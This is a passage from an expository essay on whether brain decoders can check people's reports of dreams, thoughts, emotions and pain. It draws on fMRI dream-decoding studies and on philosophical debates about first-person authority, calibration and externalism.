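Across the three men, 405 pairs of categories had enough dreams to test, and the classifiers did reliably better than chance on 137 of them. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would have produced about 20 such results. They also combined the classifiers into detectors that gave each category a score, and these worked reliably for 18 of the 60 categories. Some of the other 42 appeared in only ten or so reports, too few for a strong test.

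Reports of the decoder's overall accuracy differ. Science News reported in *Dream contents deciphered by computer* that the decoder picked the right one of two objects 70% of the time on average, while Smithsonian Magazine put its accuracy at 60%. The 60% may be an average over all pairs, and the 70% an average over the pairs that the classifiers separated best. In Scientific American's *Scientists Read Dreams*, an early account of the work, Kamitani said that the team could predict whether a man was in the dream with 75–80% accuracy. That figure means little unless we know how many of the dreams included a man. If a quarter of them did, someone who always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time.

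The pattern across brain areas is more persuasive. Decoding worked better from the higher visual cortex, which responds to whole objects, than from the early visual areas. Within the higher visual cortex, an area that responds to faces was best for decoding categories of people, and an area that responds to places was best for categories such as street and building. A general change in the brain, such as deepening sleep, would be unlikely to improve decoding of people in one area and buildings in the other.

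### Contents that the decoder found and the sleeper did not mention

The scores for reported categories were highest in the last 15 seconds before waking. ATR, the researchers' institute, suggested in a 2013 press release, *睡眠中の脳活動パターンから見ている夢の内容の解読に成功*, that earlier activity might also have represented dream content, which the men had forgotten by the time they woke. If so, the decoder's apparent failures from earlier in the night are partly due to forgetting. But the activity might equally have had nothing to do with a dream, and there is no report that could settle the question.

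When one of the three participants was woken for the 118th time, he said he had been looking at some kind of written characters. The "character" score was high, but so were the scores for "book" and "computer-screen", which he had not mentioned. Horikawa, Miyawaki and Kamitani suggest in *Visualizing Mind from Human Brain Activity* that he may have dreamed of both without reporting them.

It is plausible that the dreamers saw things they didn't report, since someone who has just woken up and has half a minute to talk will leave things out. But the classifiers learned from photographs, and photographs of books and computer screens usually contain writing. A classifier could therefore give "book" a high score whenever brain activity resembles the activity that writing produces, even if the dream contained no book. Both explanations predict that the unreported categories would be related to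 the reported ones, as they were.

Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by showing awake people written characters with no book in sight and measuring how high the "book" score goes. If the score rose much higher during a dream of writing, that would be some evidence that the dream included a book. Asking the sleeper directly whether there was a book would be simpler, but as the experiments on choice show, people may agree with a suggestion.

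### A decoder trained without any dream categories

In the 2013 experiment, the dream reports still influenced the decoder, because the researchers used them to choose which categories of picture to train it on. Horikawa and Kamitani (2017) removed this influence in *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* by training a new decoder on scans of two of the men looking at 1,200 pictures from 150 categories chosen without regard to the dreams.

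The researchers trained this decoder to predict an image-recognition network's activations for each picture, rather than a category, from the brain scan. Given a scan from just before waking, it predicted the activations that the network would compute for a picture of whatever the man was dreaming about. The researchers compared this prediction with the average activations for two categories, one that the man had reported and one from a list of 15,314 alternatives. They counted the decoder as right if its prediction correlated better with the average for the reported category.

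The decoder beat chance in 43 of the 56 combinations of brain area and network layer tested, although the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Accuracy was lower than for pictures that the men saw or deliberately imagined. For this test the researchers averaged the brain activity over all the awakenings with the same reported category, so it doesn't show that they could identify an object from one dream. A separate analysis of single awakenings found a weak relationship between the predicted numbers and the reports.

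The 2017 experiment reused the sleep recordings from 2013, so it did not test the method on new sleepers. It shows that the earlier success did not depend on training the decoder with categories taken from the dream reports.

### EEG signs that someone is dreaming

Some researchers ask only whether a sleeper is dreaming, and past physiological markers of dreaming turned out to be incomplete. *Reporting dream experience* (Windt, 2013), a philosophical article, recounts how Aserinsky and Kleitman discovered in 1953 that people's eyes move rapidly during certain periods of sleep. They woke people 27 times in these periods and heard a detailed dream 20 times. People woken at other times often had nothing to report, and early researchers took this as strong evidence that they had not been dreaming.

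In effect, the researchers had a yes-or-no decoder for dreaming, calibrated on people's reports. Later reports showed that it missed dreams, because people woken from non-REM sleep often describe them. All the dreams that Horikawa and colleagues decoded came from non-REM sleep.

In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) looked for a marker of dreaming that works in both REM and non-REM sleep. They recorded high-density EEG, woke people many times a night and asked what they had been experiencing just before. Some people described a dream, some said they had experienced nothing, and some felt sure they had been dreaming but couldn't recall what about, which researchers call a white dream. In both kinds of sleep, people who described a dream had shown less low-frequency electrical activity over the back of the cortex than people who reported nothing. By monitoring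 this region in real time, the researchers predicted whether someone in non-REM sleep would report a dream, and were right about 87% of the time.

People who reported white dreams, where they felt they had dreamt but remembered nothing about the dream, showed a similar reduction in slow activity to people who could describe one. If the reduction only made dreams easier to remember, they should have looked like people who had no dream. This favours the view that the marker tracks the experience, though not conclusively, since the feeling of having dreamt is itself a memory. Someone who dreamt and forgot even that would say "nothing", and the researchers would have counted that awakening as dreamless.

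White dreams, in which people report having dreamed but can't recall what the dream was about, are common. Windt cites a study in which they made up more than a third of the reports from non-REM sleep. She points out that a person can correctly report that an experience occurred without being able to describe it, so missing details alone are not a reason to distrust a report.

### Answers from within a dream

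In a lucid dream, the sleeper knows that she is dreaming. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, used this to get reports during the dream. Four laboratories tested 36 people, including some with little experience of lucid dreaming. The experimenters asked questions through speech and other means, and the sleepers answered with agreed movements of the eyes or face, since most other muscles are paralysed in REM sleep. For example, a sleeper asked for eight minus six could answer by moving her eyes from left to right twice.

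The experimenters asked 158 questions after the person had signalled that she was lucid and while the recordings showed REM sleep. They received 29 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 28 too unclear to score. The other 96 questions got no answer. All the correct answers came from 6 of the 36 people.

Those answers are stronger evidence than their number suggests, because the experimenter knows what eight minus six is and can check the answer without relying on the sleeper's memory or on a decoder. Correct answers show that a sleeper can take in a question, work out the reply and send it. The recording carried a message that the person meant to send, as it did with the patient who answered questions by imagining tennis.

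But a dreamer who answers a sum correctly tells the experimenter little about the rest of the dream. If a lucid dreamer signals that she sees a red car, the experimenter can't check this any better than if she had reported it after waking, although she has had less time to forget. Lucid dreamers may also be unusual, so findings about them may not apply to ordinary dreams.

### Mind-wandering and emotions at rest

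Thoughts that arise while a person is awake and idle are nearly as hard to check as dreams. Hung and Hsieh (2021), in *Mind wandering in sensory cortices*, scanned three people for about ten hours each while they stared at a fixation point and tried not to think of anything. Every 45 to 90 seconds, a question appeared asking how focused they were. If they had drifted off, they also reported whether the thought had involved, for example, images, sounds or emotions, and what kind. Participants could report a lapse whenever they noticed one, but none ever did so before the question appeared.

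Each person produced more than 200 episodes of mind-wandering. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish purely visual thoughts from purely auditory ones, and thoughts of faces from thoughts of objects, using activity in sensory areas during the ten seconds or so before the question. It beat a shuffled-label baseline in several areas, but the areas differed from person to person.

Few thoughts were purely of one kind. One participant had 24 purely visual episodes and 11 purely auditory ones. The researchers trained on half of these and tested on the other half, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The average is stable, but every split draws on the same 35 episodes, so the narrow range of results across splits understates the uncertainty.

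This decoder also depends on reports more heavily than the dream decoder does, because they supplied both the training labels and the test labels.

In *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016) applied existing decoders to new people resting in a scanner. They had trained these decoders in earlier work on brain scans of people watching films and listening to music that evoked six emotions, such as fear and amusement, or a neutral state. In one experiment, 21 people let their minds wander and, at intervals of at least 30 seconds, moved a cursor to show how they felt. The decoder's classifications of the ten seconds before each rating matched the rating 27.9% of the time.

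The researchers put chance agreement at 21.5%, higher than the 14% expected if all seven options were equally likely, because both the decoder and the people chose neutral and amusement most often. The decoder matched people's ratings about six percentage points more often than chance, which is a small advantage. When the decoder and a rating differ, the experiment doesn't show whether the decoder misread the brain activity or the person chose the wrong point on the screen.

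The researchers also had checks that didn't rely on moment-by-moment ratings. Earlier work had found that anxiety, measured by bodily signs and questionnaires, peaks when people enter the scanner. In resting scans of 499 people, the decoder's fear scores were likewise highest at the start and then fell. That is encouraging, but the sadness scores fell faster still, which the earlier work on anxiety doesn't explain. People with higher depression scores spent more of the scan in states the decoder classed as sad, but the difference was small, and the depression scores came from a questionnaire, which is another kind of report.

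### Malcolm's argument that dreams are not experiences

All this research assumes that a dream report describes something the person experienced while asleep. The philosopher Norman Malcolm rejected that assumption in *Dreaming* (1959), partly in reaction to early work on REM sleep. According to Windt, he held that the criteria people use to apply a concept entirely determine its meaning, and that the only criterion for dreaming is that someone wakes and tells a dream. He argued that nothing a sleeper does could show that she is dreaming now, because talking or moving in response to a dream would show that she was partly awake. He also thought that, as a matter of logic, a person in any state of consciousness is not sound asleep.

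In Malcolm's view, the researchers who used eye movements to determine when dreams occurred and how long they lasted had replaced the ordinary concept of dreaming with a new one. He would presumably have made the same objection to a dream decoder, and would have said that the people who answered arithmetic problems in their sleep were not sound asleep.

Critics such as Hilary Putnam objected to the theory of meaning behind the argument. They held that people can understand a claim, and have good reason to believe it, without a criterion that settles it for certain. Doctors, for instance, came to diagnose many diseases by causes that nobody knew when the diseases got their names. Windt adds a reply that seems decisive. Even if Malcolm were right about the word "experience", that wouldn't show what happens in a sleeping person. Whether it is like anything to dream is a question of fact, which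 has to be answered with evidence rather than an analysis of how people use words.

### Dennett's alternative

In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), Daniel Dennett accepted that whether dreams are experiences is an empirical question, but argued that the evidence for the usual answer was weaker than people assumed. On the usual view, a sleeper has an experience, stores a memory of it and describes the memory on waking. Dennett suggested that the brain might compose the memory without any experience. It could do this during sleep and store the memory until waking, or do it at the moment of waking. Either way, the person would remember events that she never experienced, even in a dream.

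He drew on dreams that seem to anticipate the alarm clock. In one, a dreamer searches for a lost goat for what seems like a long time, finds it, and hears it bleat, and the bleat turns out to be the alarm. If the dream unfolded in order, its story led up to a sound that had not yet happened. There is no puzzle if the brain put the story together after the alarm went off, or chose a ready-made one with a suitable ending.

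Dennett argued that a sincere, detailed report fits both accounts equally well, since the person would have the same memory either way. He did not claim that dreams actually work the way he suggested. The stocking experiment and the split-brain patient make his suggestion less strange than it first seems, because they show people giving convincing accounts of events that did not happen as described.

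### Windt's defence of dream reports

Windt argues that researchers should trust dream reports by default, provided they collect them under good conditions and soon after the dream. She calls this the transparency assumption. It also applies to reports of not having dreamt, since the discoveries about REM sleep relied on both kinds of report. Without this assumption, she argues, scientists could study what people say about dreams but not the dreams themselves.

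That argument shows that dream researchers need the assumption, but not that it is true, since a science might depend on something false. Windt therefore also argues that the best explanation of why people report dreams is that they had them. How good this explanation is depends on how well it accounts for other evidence, including evidence from decoding.

The conditions she sets also matter, and Horikawa and colleagues' method fits them well. Within moments of being woken by an experimenter, their sleepers described what they had seen. Someone who tells a dream over breakfast has had far more time to forget it or tidy it up, so the laboratory evidence doesn't show that their account is reliable.

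### Whether decoding before waking counts against Dennett

The men probably did not make up their dreams on waking, because their brain activity beforehand was related to what they reported. The relationship was strongest in the seconds before the experimenters woke them. In the 2017 analysis it peaked within ten seconds before waking, with no correction for the lag in the fMRI signal, so the neural activity responsible probably came a little earlier. The researchers also excluded awakenings where the EEG suggested that the man was already awake.

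The evidence covers only objects and scenes in the brief dreams of three men at sleep onset. Some dreams, such as those that end with an alarm clock, could still be put together on waking. A report could also combine a few images from sleep with a story that the waking person adds to link them. The decoder detected categories such as "street" and "male", so its results don't show whether the story was dreamed or added later.

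The decoding results don't rule out Dennett's other version, in which the brain composes the memory during sleep without any experience. Composing a scene with a street in it would presumably involve the areas that process streets, so a decoder would succeed whether or not the sleeper experienced anything. Experiments on masked pictures support this worry, since decoders can identify a picture's category from activity in the visual cortex when the viewer reports seeing nothing.

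Behaviour during sleep is better evidence against this version. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder lack the usual paralysis and act out their dreams. *Investigation on Neurobiological Mechanisms of Dreaming in the New Decade*, a review, describes a study in which the direction of these patients' eye movements largely matched the scene they were acting out. Their brains were producing something that guided their actions at the time, which a memory stored for later would not need to do. Lucid dreamers are stronger evidence because, while asleep, they answer questions that no memory prepared in advance could have included.

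A sceptic can still say that sleepers do all this without experiencing anything, but the same objection was already raised against the command tests in unresponsive patients, and it isn't specific to dreams.

### How independent the decoder is

The dream decoder can provide some evidence about whether dream reports are accurate, even though researchers score it against those reports. It learned from pictures on a screen, where the experimenters knew the right answer, so it is partly independent of the reports. A simple calculation shows how much evidence this provides.

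Suppose that a decoder and a report each identify which of two objects was in a dream. The report is right with probability *r* and the decoder with probability *d*, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is:

A = r × d + (1 − r) × (1 − d)

If the decoder and the dream reports agree 70% of the time and neither is worse than guessing, both must be right at least 70% of the time. Either one could be right only 70% of the time if the other were perfect. At 60% agreement, the minimum for each is 60%. So agreement with an imperfect decoder is evidence that the reports are better than guesses, even though no one else saw the dream.

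The calculation assumes that the decoder's errors are unrelated to those in the reports. The dream decoder was trained on scans taken while a participant looked at photographs, so his habits in describing his dreams could not affect what it learned. In the 2017 experiment, his reports didn't determine the choice of photographs either. The assumption is much less safe for the mind-wandering decoder, because it was trained on the reports, including any consistent errors in them. High agreement between that decoder and the reports could mean that both make the same mistakes.

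Even if the decoder's errors are unrelated to errors in the sleepers' reports, the agreement rate can't show which is more accurate. The two would agree 70% of the time if the reports were right 90% of the time and the decoder 75%, or if those accuracies were swapped. When they disagree, the report would be right three times out of four in the first case but only once in four in the second. If the decoder predicts a book that the sleeper doesn't mention, deciding which is right therefore requires further evidence about how accurate each of them is.

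## How conflicts between measurement and report are settled in people

When the dream decoder gave a high score to a book that the sleeper had not mentioned, nobody could say whether the decoder or the sleeper was right. The traditional answer is to believe the person. In *Brainreading of perceptual experiences*, the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont gives the example of someone who reports seeing a pink elephant. Other people may deny that the elephant exists, but not that the person is experiencing one. De Vignemont asks whether this still holds if a scientist can use brain imaging to know what someone is seeing, or even hallucinating, as well as or better than that person does.

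### Versions of first-person authority

First-person authority comes in several strengths. Suppose a patient says that she is in pain and a scan suggests that she isn't. If her judgement is infallible, it cannot be false, so the scan must be wrong. If it is incorrigible, it could be false, but no outside evidence could justify correcting it. If it is merely reliable, she is probably right, but strong enough evidence could show otherwise.

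Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, accepts that introspection is generally reliable but argues that it is neither infallible nor incorrigible. He points out that to report an experience, a person has to remember, interpret and classify it, and these processes sometimes fail.

Some philosophers still defend infallibility for one narrow kind of judgement. When someone sips wine and judges that the taste is "like this", where "this" refers directly to the taste she is having, they argue that she can't be wrong because the word picks out the taste whatever it is. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, notes that not everyone accepts this account, and that error becomes possible as soon as she categorises the taste or describes it to somebody. Any report in an experiment involves categorising or describing an experience,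 so a participant who presses the "invisible" button could be wrong even if the account is correct.

Researchers usually give priority to a subject's introspective reports because these express the subject's own view of the experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness*.

### The argument from calibration

The neuroscientist Morten Overgaard defends this priority without claiming that introspection is infallible. Overgaard and Sandberg (2021) give most of the argument in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, and Pauen draws the conclusion about conflicts from another of Overgaard's papers. It runs as follows:

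1. Nobody can check a report of an experience from outside, because only the person has access to the experience.
2. Researchers know that some behaviour or brain activity indicates an experience only because it has accompanied reports of that experience.
3. A measure established in this way cannot be more precise about the experience than the reports were.
4. The measure therefore cannot overrule a report when the two conflict.

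Overgaard and Sandberg ask why anyone thinks that working memory has more to do with consciousness than the appendix does. Their answer is that we know this only from introspection. (The command tests in unresponsive patients largely escape the argument, because there the recording carries the patient's own message.)

Overgaard and Sandberg acknowledge that the argument does not imply that any particular report is accurate. They also describe privileged access as an assumption that may be false and that their own method cannot test. In *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) respond to experiments in which punishing certain visibility ratings with sounds or the loss of money shifted people's ratings. They reply that punishment would distort the answers to almost any psychological test, but they agree that a rating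 of "no experience" may conceal a very faint experience and that no scale is immune to this.

Their remedy is to improve the question. In the first study with their method, people watched briefly flashed, masked shapes and built their own scale of clarity, adding and dropping steps until they could use all of them. They all ended up with four steps: "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". When people chose "no experience" on this scale, their guesses about the shapes were at chance. In studies by the same group and others that offered only two options, people who denied seeing anything still guessed much better than chance. Part of the conflict between report and performance therefore came from forcing people with a faint impression to call it either seen or unseen.

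The four-step scale may err in the other direction. Its instructions reserve "no experience" for trials without even the faintest sensation that something was there, so a cautious participant might label a hunch as a glimpse, and some unconscious perception would go unrecorded.

### Weighing all the evidence

Pauen thinks the idea of a privilege owes much of its appeal to people picturing every conflict as one person's word against another's. If researchers had only two sources, they would need a rule, fixed in advance, about which to believe. Usually they also have evidence from the person's behaviour, injuries and physiology, and from what other people in the same condition report. They can then look for the explanation that best accounts for all the evidence, as they would in any other science. Ideally, that explanation also shows why the rejected source was wrong.

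A measure can depend on reports in general and still give us good reason to reject a particular one, which answers part of the argument from calibration. Doctors learned what damage to the visual cortex does partly by asking many patients what they could see, but they don't have to believe every later patient. Similarly, a dictionary writer whose only evidence is how people use words can still say that somebody has used a word wrongly.

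### Blind patients who say that they can see

People with Anton's syndrome have severe damage to the visual cortex but insist that they can see. Pauen lists four kinds of evidence against this claim. First, when a psychiatrist asks to shake hands and holds out his left hand, the patient holds out her right, and she may describe a tie he isn't wearing or a window in a windowless room. Second, the damage makes sight virtually impossible. Third, her descriptions are stereotyped and contain only what anyone would expect in an examination room, unlike the accounts of people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have visual hallucinations. Finally, there are neurological explanations of why such damage might lead someone to confabulate.

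Pauen concludes that the patients are blind and sincerely mistaken. Mckilliam agrees that nobody thinks neutrality is appropriate here. But the patient makes two claims, and the evidence against one is stronger than the evidence against the other. "I can see this room" is a claim about her relation to the room, and the imaginary tie is enough to refute it. A defender of first-person authority can accept that this claim is false, just as he accepts that there is no pink elephant.

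First-person authority is supposed to protect the claim "I am having visual experiences." A patient who hallucinated a tie would fail the same tests of sight, so only the other evidence counts against that claim. The stereotyped descriptions make hallucination unlikely, but they don't exclude a vague visual impression shaped by expectation. Pauen allows that a critic might propose hallucinations, and suggests looking for neurological markers of them. Researchers would have to establish those markers using reports from people who do hallucinate. Pauen regards this as normal scientific practice, while Overgaard thinks it limits what the markers can show. Anton's syndrome is therefore conclusive evidence that people can be wrong about whether they can see, and good but less conclusive evidence that they can be wrong about whether they are having visual experiences.

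### Wounded people who feel no pain

Severely wounded people under great stress sometimes deny that they are in pain. Pauen thinks they are right, even though torn tissue normally hurts. Mechanisms in the spinal cord can block pain signals on their way to the brain, so an observer who infers pain from the wound can be mistaken.

The two cases differ in how close the outside evidence is to the disputed state. A leg wound causes pain through a series of events that can be interrupted before it reaches the brain. Damage to the visual cortex affects a part of the brain that sight requires.

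The spinal mechanism shows that painless wounds are possible, but not that a given soldier felt nothing. He might be stoical, be too distracted to notice his pain, or have forgotten it by the time a doctor asks. If the signals never reached his brain, a scan should show little of the activity that normally accompanies pain. Strong activity of that kind would cast doubt on his denial, but the test would be hard to run on a battlefield. Even without a scan, doctors who know about the mechanism are less likely to infer pain from a wound suffered under stress.

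Measurements can also support an unusual report. Most people who look at an ambiguous picture see it first one way and then the other, but some say they see both versions at once. *Seeing Double* investigated these reports rather than dismissing them as mistakes, and found behavioural and neurophysiological differences that gave first evidence for a distinct state.

### When the evidence is evenly balanced

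Blindsight is harder to settle. After damage to the primary visual cortex, some people can detect, locate and even identify objects that they deny seeing. Some researchers accept the denials and conclude that the brain can process a great deal unconsciously. Others think the patients have faint conscious vision that they don't acknowledge.

Mckilliam compares this with hearing from two equally reliable friends, one of whom says it's raining and the other that it isn't. Without further evidence, it is reasonable to suspend judgement, because choosing one friend would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers' choices about blindsight are likely to follow whichever theory of consciousness they already favour. Some of the disagreement may come from the question asked, as it did with the masked shapes. Overgaard's group used the four-step scale with one blindsight patient and found that the patient's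 performance relied on vague vision. Another group got the same result with a second patient.

In Mckilliam's general solution, researchers first trust reports provisionally. They then look for behaviour and brain processes that accompany the reports so regularly that a common mechanism is the best explanation. When a report later conflicts with the other evidence, they use what they know about the mechanism to decide which to trust.

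His example is mental imagery. People with aphantasia say that they have no mental pictures, and they typically score below 20 out of 80 on a questionnaire about how vivid their images are. Three physiological findings fit what they say:

- If most people imagine a green grid and then see a green grid with one eye and a red grid with the other, they are more likely to see the green one first. In people with aphantasia, this effect is almost absent.
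- Frightening stories raise the skin conductance of people with aphantasia less than that of other people, although frightening photographs affect both groups about equally.
- Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of an object that they imagine, but those of people with aphantasia don't, even though their pupils react normally to real light.

Suppose someone claims to have vivid mental images but shows none of these effects. The tests may have gone wrong, or they may not track imagery. If nobody can find a fault in the tests, and they work well on other people, the most likely explanation is that she is mistaken about her images.

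The problem is harder when someone denies having mental images but shows all three effects, because their brain might form images unconsciously. Mckilliam proposes searching the population for people whose imagery is only unconscious. Such people should differ from everyone else in their thinking and brain activity. If the search finds no such group, the person who denies having images is probably wrong.

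Finding a separate group would settle less than he suggests, since its members might have images and describe them differently. The physiological evidence is also mixed. In one study, people with low questionnaire scores rotated shapes in their minds much as others did, taking longer for larger angles. In the experiment on remembered gratings, decoders recovered the tilt from activity in the visual areas of both weak and strong imagers. Even so, the procedure shows researchers what further evidence to collect, unlike a rule about whom to believe.

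### The ceiling problem

The reports used to establish a measure may all be wrong in the same way. Pauen calls this worry the ceiling problem. It comes from the third step of Overgaard's argument, which says that a measure cannot become more accurate than the reports that established it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of error in the reports.

Suppose that people rate pain from 0 to 100, and write a single rating as

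r = x + b + e

where *x* is the pain actually felt, *b* is a bias that everyone shares, and *e* is a random error that differs each time. A decoder that learns from *n* ratings of equal pains learns roughly their average. The random error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bias stays the same. If the true pain is 50, everyone understates it by 5 points and the random errors have a standard deviation of 15, a single rating is typically about 16 points off. The average of 100 ratings is typically about 5 points off, and no number of further ratings would bring it much closer.

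If brain activity tracks pain well, a decoder trained on many reports can be more accurate than any one of them, because random errors average out. Mckilliam distinguishes these random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, from systematic errors, which repetition won't remove. Systematic errors do limit the decoder's accuracy, and to correct them researchers need evidence other than more reports of the same kind.

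### How thermometers became better than touch

The usual precedent is the measurement of temperature. Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* describes how early scientists checked thermoscopes, instruments that respond to heat, against their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew touch was often inaccurate but had no reason to think it was wrong in most ordinary cases, and in those cases the thermoscope agreed with it.

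They also knew that touch can fail. If someone keeps one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. It can't be both, and the thermoscope doesn't have this problem. The thermoscope was as good as touch where touch was trustworthy and better where it wasn't. Michel concludes that scientists can calibrate one imperfect method against another, including in the study of consciousness.

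Mckilliam objects that in this example the thermoscope reading didn't override anything, because the sensations in the two hands already conflicted. The reports of a blindsight patient who consistently denies seeing contain no such conflict. Researchers also can't assume that two people, or one person on two trials, have the same experience.

He therefore uses a different example, in which someone puts a hand in one bucket, which feels cold, and then in another, which feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Her sensations don't contradict each other, since the buckets could differ in temperature. But touch and thermometers agree so often that they probably respond to the same thing, and if nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer, the better explanation is that touch has misled her. Here a measure does overrule the kind of evidence that first supported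 it. The example is convincing partly because anyone can check the buckets again with a second thermometer, which nobody can do with a past experience.

A thermometer can also make finer distinctions than skin can. Pauen explains that its makers can measure an effect between two extreme temperatures and fill in the values between them. A hand can't tell 40.0°C from 40.1°C, but a scale can if the makers know how the liquid and the glass expand. They had to test that knowledge too, and Michel describes how De Luc and Regnault compared thermometers containing air, mercury or alcohol and made from different kinds of glass. Coarse observations were enough to start with, and the precision came from physical regularities that don't depend on anyone's sense of touch.

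### A brain measure of pain

Pauen's main candidate for a similar advance in the study of the mind is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), which Wager and colleagues introduced in 2013. An algorithm learned to estimate pain from the pattern of fMRI activity in areas of the brain that respond to painful stimulation. According to Pauen, it distinguishes up to six degrees of pain from heat on the skin. It also separates such pain from the anticipation or memory of pain, with sensitivity and specificity well above 90%. (Sensitivity is the share of painful cases that a test identifies, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly rejects.)

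The original signature, the NPS, missed some psychological influences on pain, such as how much pain a person expects and how much control they feel they have. In 2017, Woo and colleagues trained a second classifier, SIIPS1, on the variation in their brain data that the NPS did not capture. The two together were more accurate than the NPS alone.

This improvement does not break the ceiling, because the researchers measured it by how well the classifiers matched reported pain. Pauen acknowledges that reports were essential throughout, and his case rests on a further step that the researchers did not take. Researchers could train a classifier on differences in expectation large enough for anyone to notice their effect on pain. The classifier might then also detect smaller differences that people can't report, much as a thermometer fills in the values between two extremes. Thermometer makers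 could test how their liquids expand, but pain researchers would need some reason to think that the weak brain signal still corresponds to a difference in felt pain rather than to processing that never reaches experience.

Pauen also imagines people who receive six temperatures of painful heat and can only call the pain weak, medium or strong. The brain measure distinguishes all six temperatures in each person, and the group's average report also rises with every step in temperature. Pauen thinks these results would be a very strong reason to conclude that people feel six degrees of pain.

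The averages would look the same if people felt only three degrees of pain but differed in the temperatures at which they switched from one to the next. Suppose 10% of people feel medium instead of weak pain at the lowest temperature, and 40% do at the second lowest. The average rises, although nobody has felt anything between weak and medium. The brain measure might then be tracking heat signals in finer detail than people feel them. It would help to give each person two neighbouring temperatures in succession and ask which hurt more. If people could tell, this better report, rather than the scan, would show that their experience had more than three degrees, which the three words had hidden.

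Pauen's real example is a 2016 experiment in which Ma and colleagues gave people citalopram, an antidepressant that can also relieve pain, and applied painful heat. Reported pain and the NPS response were both lower with the drug, but only the reduction in the NPS was statistically significant. Pauen takes this as a sign that the NPS may be slightly more sensitive to pain than the reports.

A significant result on one measure and a non-significant one on another don't show that the measures differ. If the NPS fell by 2.1 standard errors and the ratings by 1.7, only the NPS would pass the usual threshold of about 2, but the gap between them would be small enough to be chance. The drug might also have reduced activity in the areas the NPS uses without changing how much the heat hurt. The NPS would then be more sensitive to citalopram but no more accurate about pain. Pauen says his examples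 only illustrate what is possible in principle, and the pain studies support no more than that.

### Eye movements as a measure of what someone sees

Eye movements are stronger evidence against the ceiling. In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image and the viewer's experience alternates between them. One eye might be shown a green grating moving right and the other a red grating moving left. Experimenters normally ask people to report each switch. But eyes also follow motion automatically, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. During rivalry they follow whichever grating the person is seeing, so researchers can record the switches without asking.

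Pauen describes how Frässle and colleagues (2014) compared eye movements with viewers' reports. In a replay condition, they showed both eyes the same grating and switched it from time to time, so they knew exactly when each change occurred. The eye movements tracked these changes more accurately than the reports did.

This breaks the ceiling for the timing of switches, which the third step of Overgaard's argument says is impossible. Researchers still rely on reports to know that people see a large, clear grating at all, but these coarse reports are enough because the precise timing comes from the display. *Semantics for Subjective Measures of Perceptual Experience* similarly suggests that objective measures in general get their validity from introspective reports, information about the stimulus and the divergence between the two.

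The result assumes that a viewer's experience changes when the picture does, which is reasonable for a clearly visible grating. It also assumes that the eyes follow experience in the same way during real rivalry, when the display stays constant and nobody has an independent record of the switches. If a viewer briefly saw a patchwork of both gratings, her eyes might still follow one of them. The direction of her eyes also doesn't indicate how vivid the red looked.

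The researchers also found that activity in central brain areas, which some theories treat as part of consciousness itself, appeared only when people had to report. This activity may be part of reporting rather than seeing, though Pauen notes that the interpretation is still debated.

Older recordings from single cells show a conflict that goes the other way. *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* (Kozuch and Kok, 2026) cites rivalry experiments in which about 80% of cells in V1 kept representing the images from both eyes. In the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, about 90% of cells alternated between the images. A decoder trained on V1 might therefore indicate that both gratings were visible throughout. Researchers accepted the viewers' reports of seeing one at a time and concluded that most of the activity in V1 does not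 determine what a person experiences.

### What a thinker can't get wrong

All these disputes assume that words mean the same thing in the decoder's output as in the person's report. Externalism, the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment, gives a reason to check this.

Its best-known example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, a woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth both say "water is wet". Their brains are in the same state, but the woman on Earth is thinking about H₂O and her double about XYZ, because those are the liquids each has dealt with.

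Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) that the woman can know what she is thinking without studying chemistry, even if chemistry partly determines what she is thinking. When she judges "I am thinking that water is wet", her judgement contains the thought that it describes. Whatever the environment contributes to the thought, it contributes equally to the judgement, so the two cannot be about different things. Both are about H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. A decoder that outputs "she is thinking about wine" cannot refute her, because making the judgement is enough to make it true.

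Critics have doubted how much knowledge this amounts to. Suppose somebody moves the woman to Twin Earth without telling her. After many years of using the local liquid, her word "water" would refer to XYZ, but she would notice no change. Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that she could not then tell, just by reflecting, whether last year's thought was about H₂O or XYZ. Burge held that people can know what they are thinking without being able to rule out such alternatives.

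Even if Burge is right, his argument protects only a small part of what people say about themselves. It covers which thought someone is having while she has it, but not her memory of an earlier thought. It also doesn't cover her explanation of why she had a thought, as the choice-blindness experiments illustrate, because a judgement about a cause doesn't contain the cause.

It doesn't cover the quality of an experience either. Judging that a pain is burning doesn't make it burning, so the judgement could be wrong. The same goes for judging that a mental image is vivid or that a masked picture was invisible. Most conflicts in perception research concern judgements like these, whose credibility depends on how reliable they are.

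### Conflicts about labels

Decoders also get their labels from an environment. Suppose researchers on Earth scan people looking at water and other liquids, and train a decoder to output "water" for the relevant pattern. They then take it to Twin Earth and scan the woman's double. Her brain activity is the same as the woman's, so the decoder outputs "water". The double, who has by now learned about both planets, says she was thinking of the liquid in her own lakes and has never come across water.

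On the externalist view, she is right. The decoder correctly identified the pattern it was trained on, but its label is wrong because the training stimuli came from Earth. If the researchers retrained it on Twin Earth, it would label the same pattern as XYZ. No scan, however detailed, could show which label is correct, because the two women's scans are identical. The researchers would have to find out which substance each woman has encountered.

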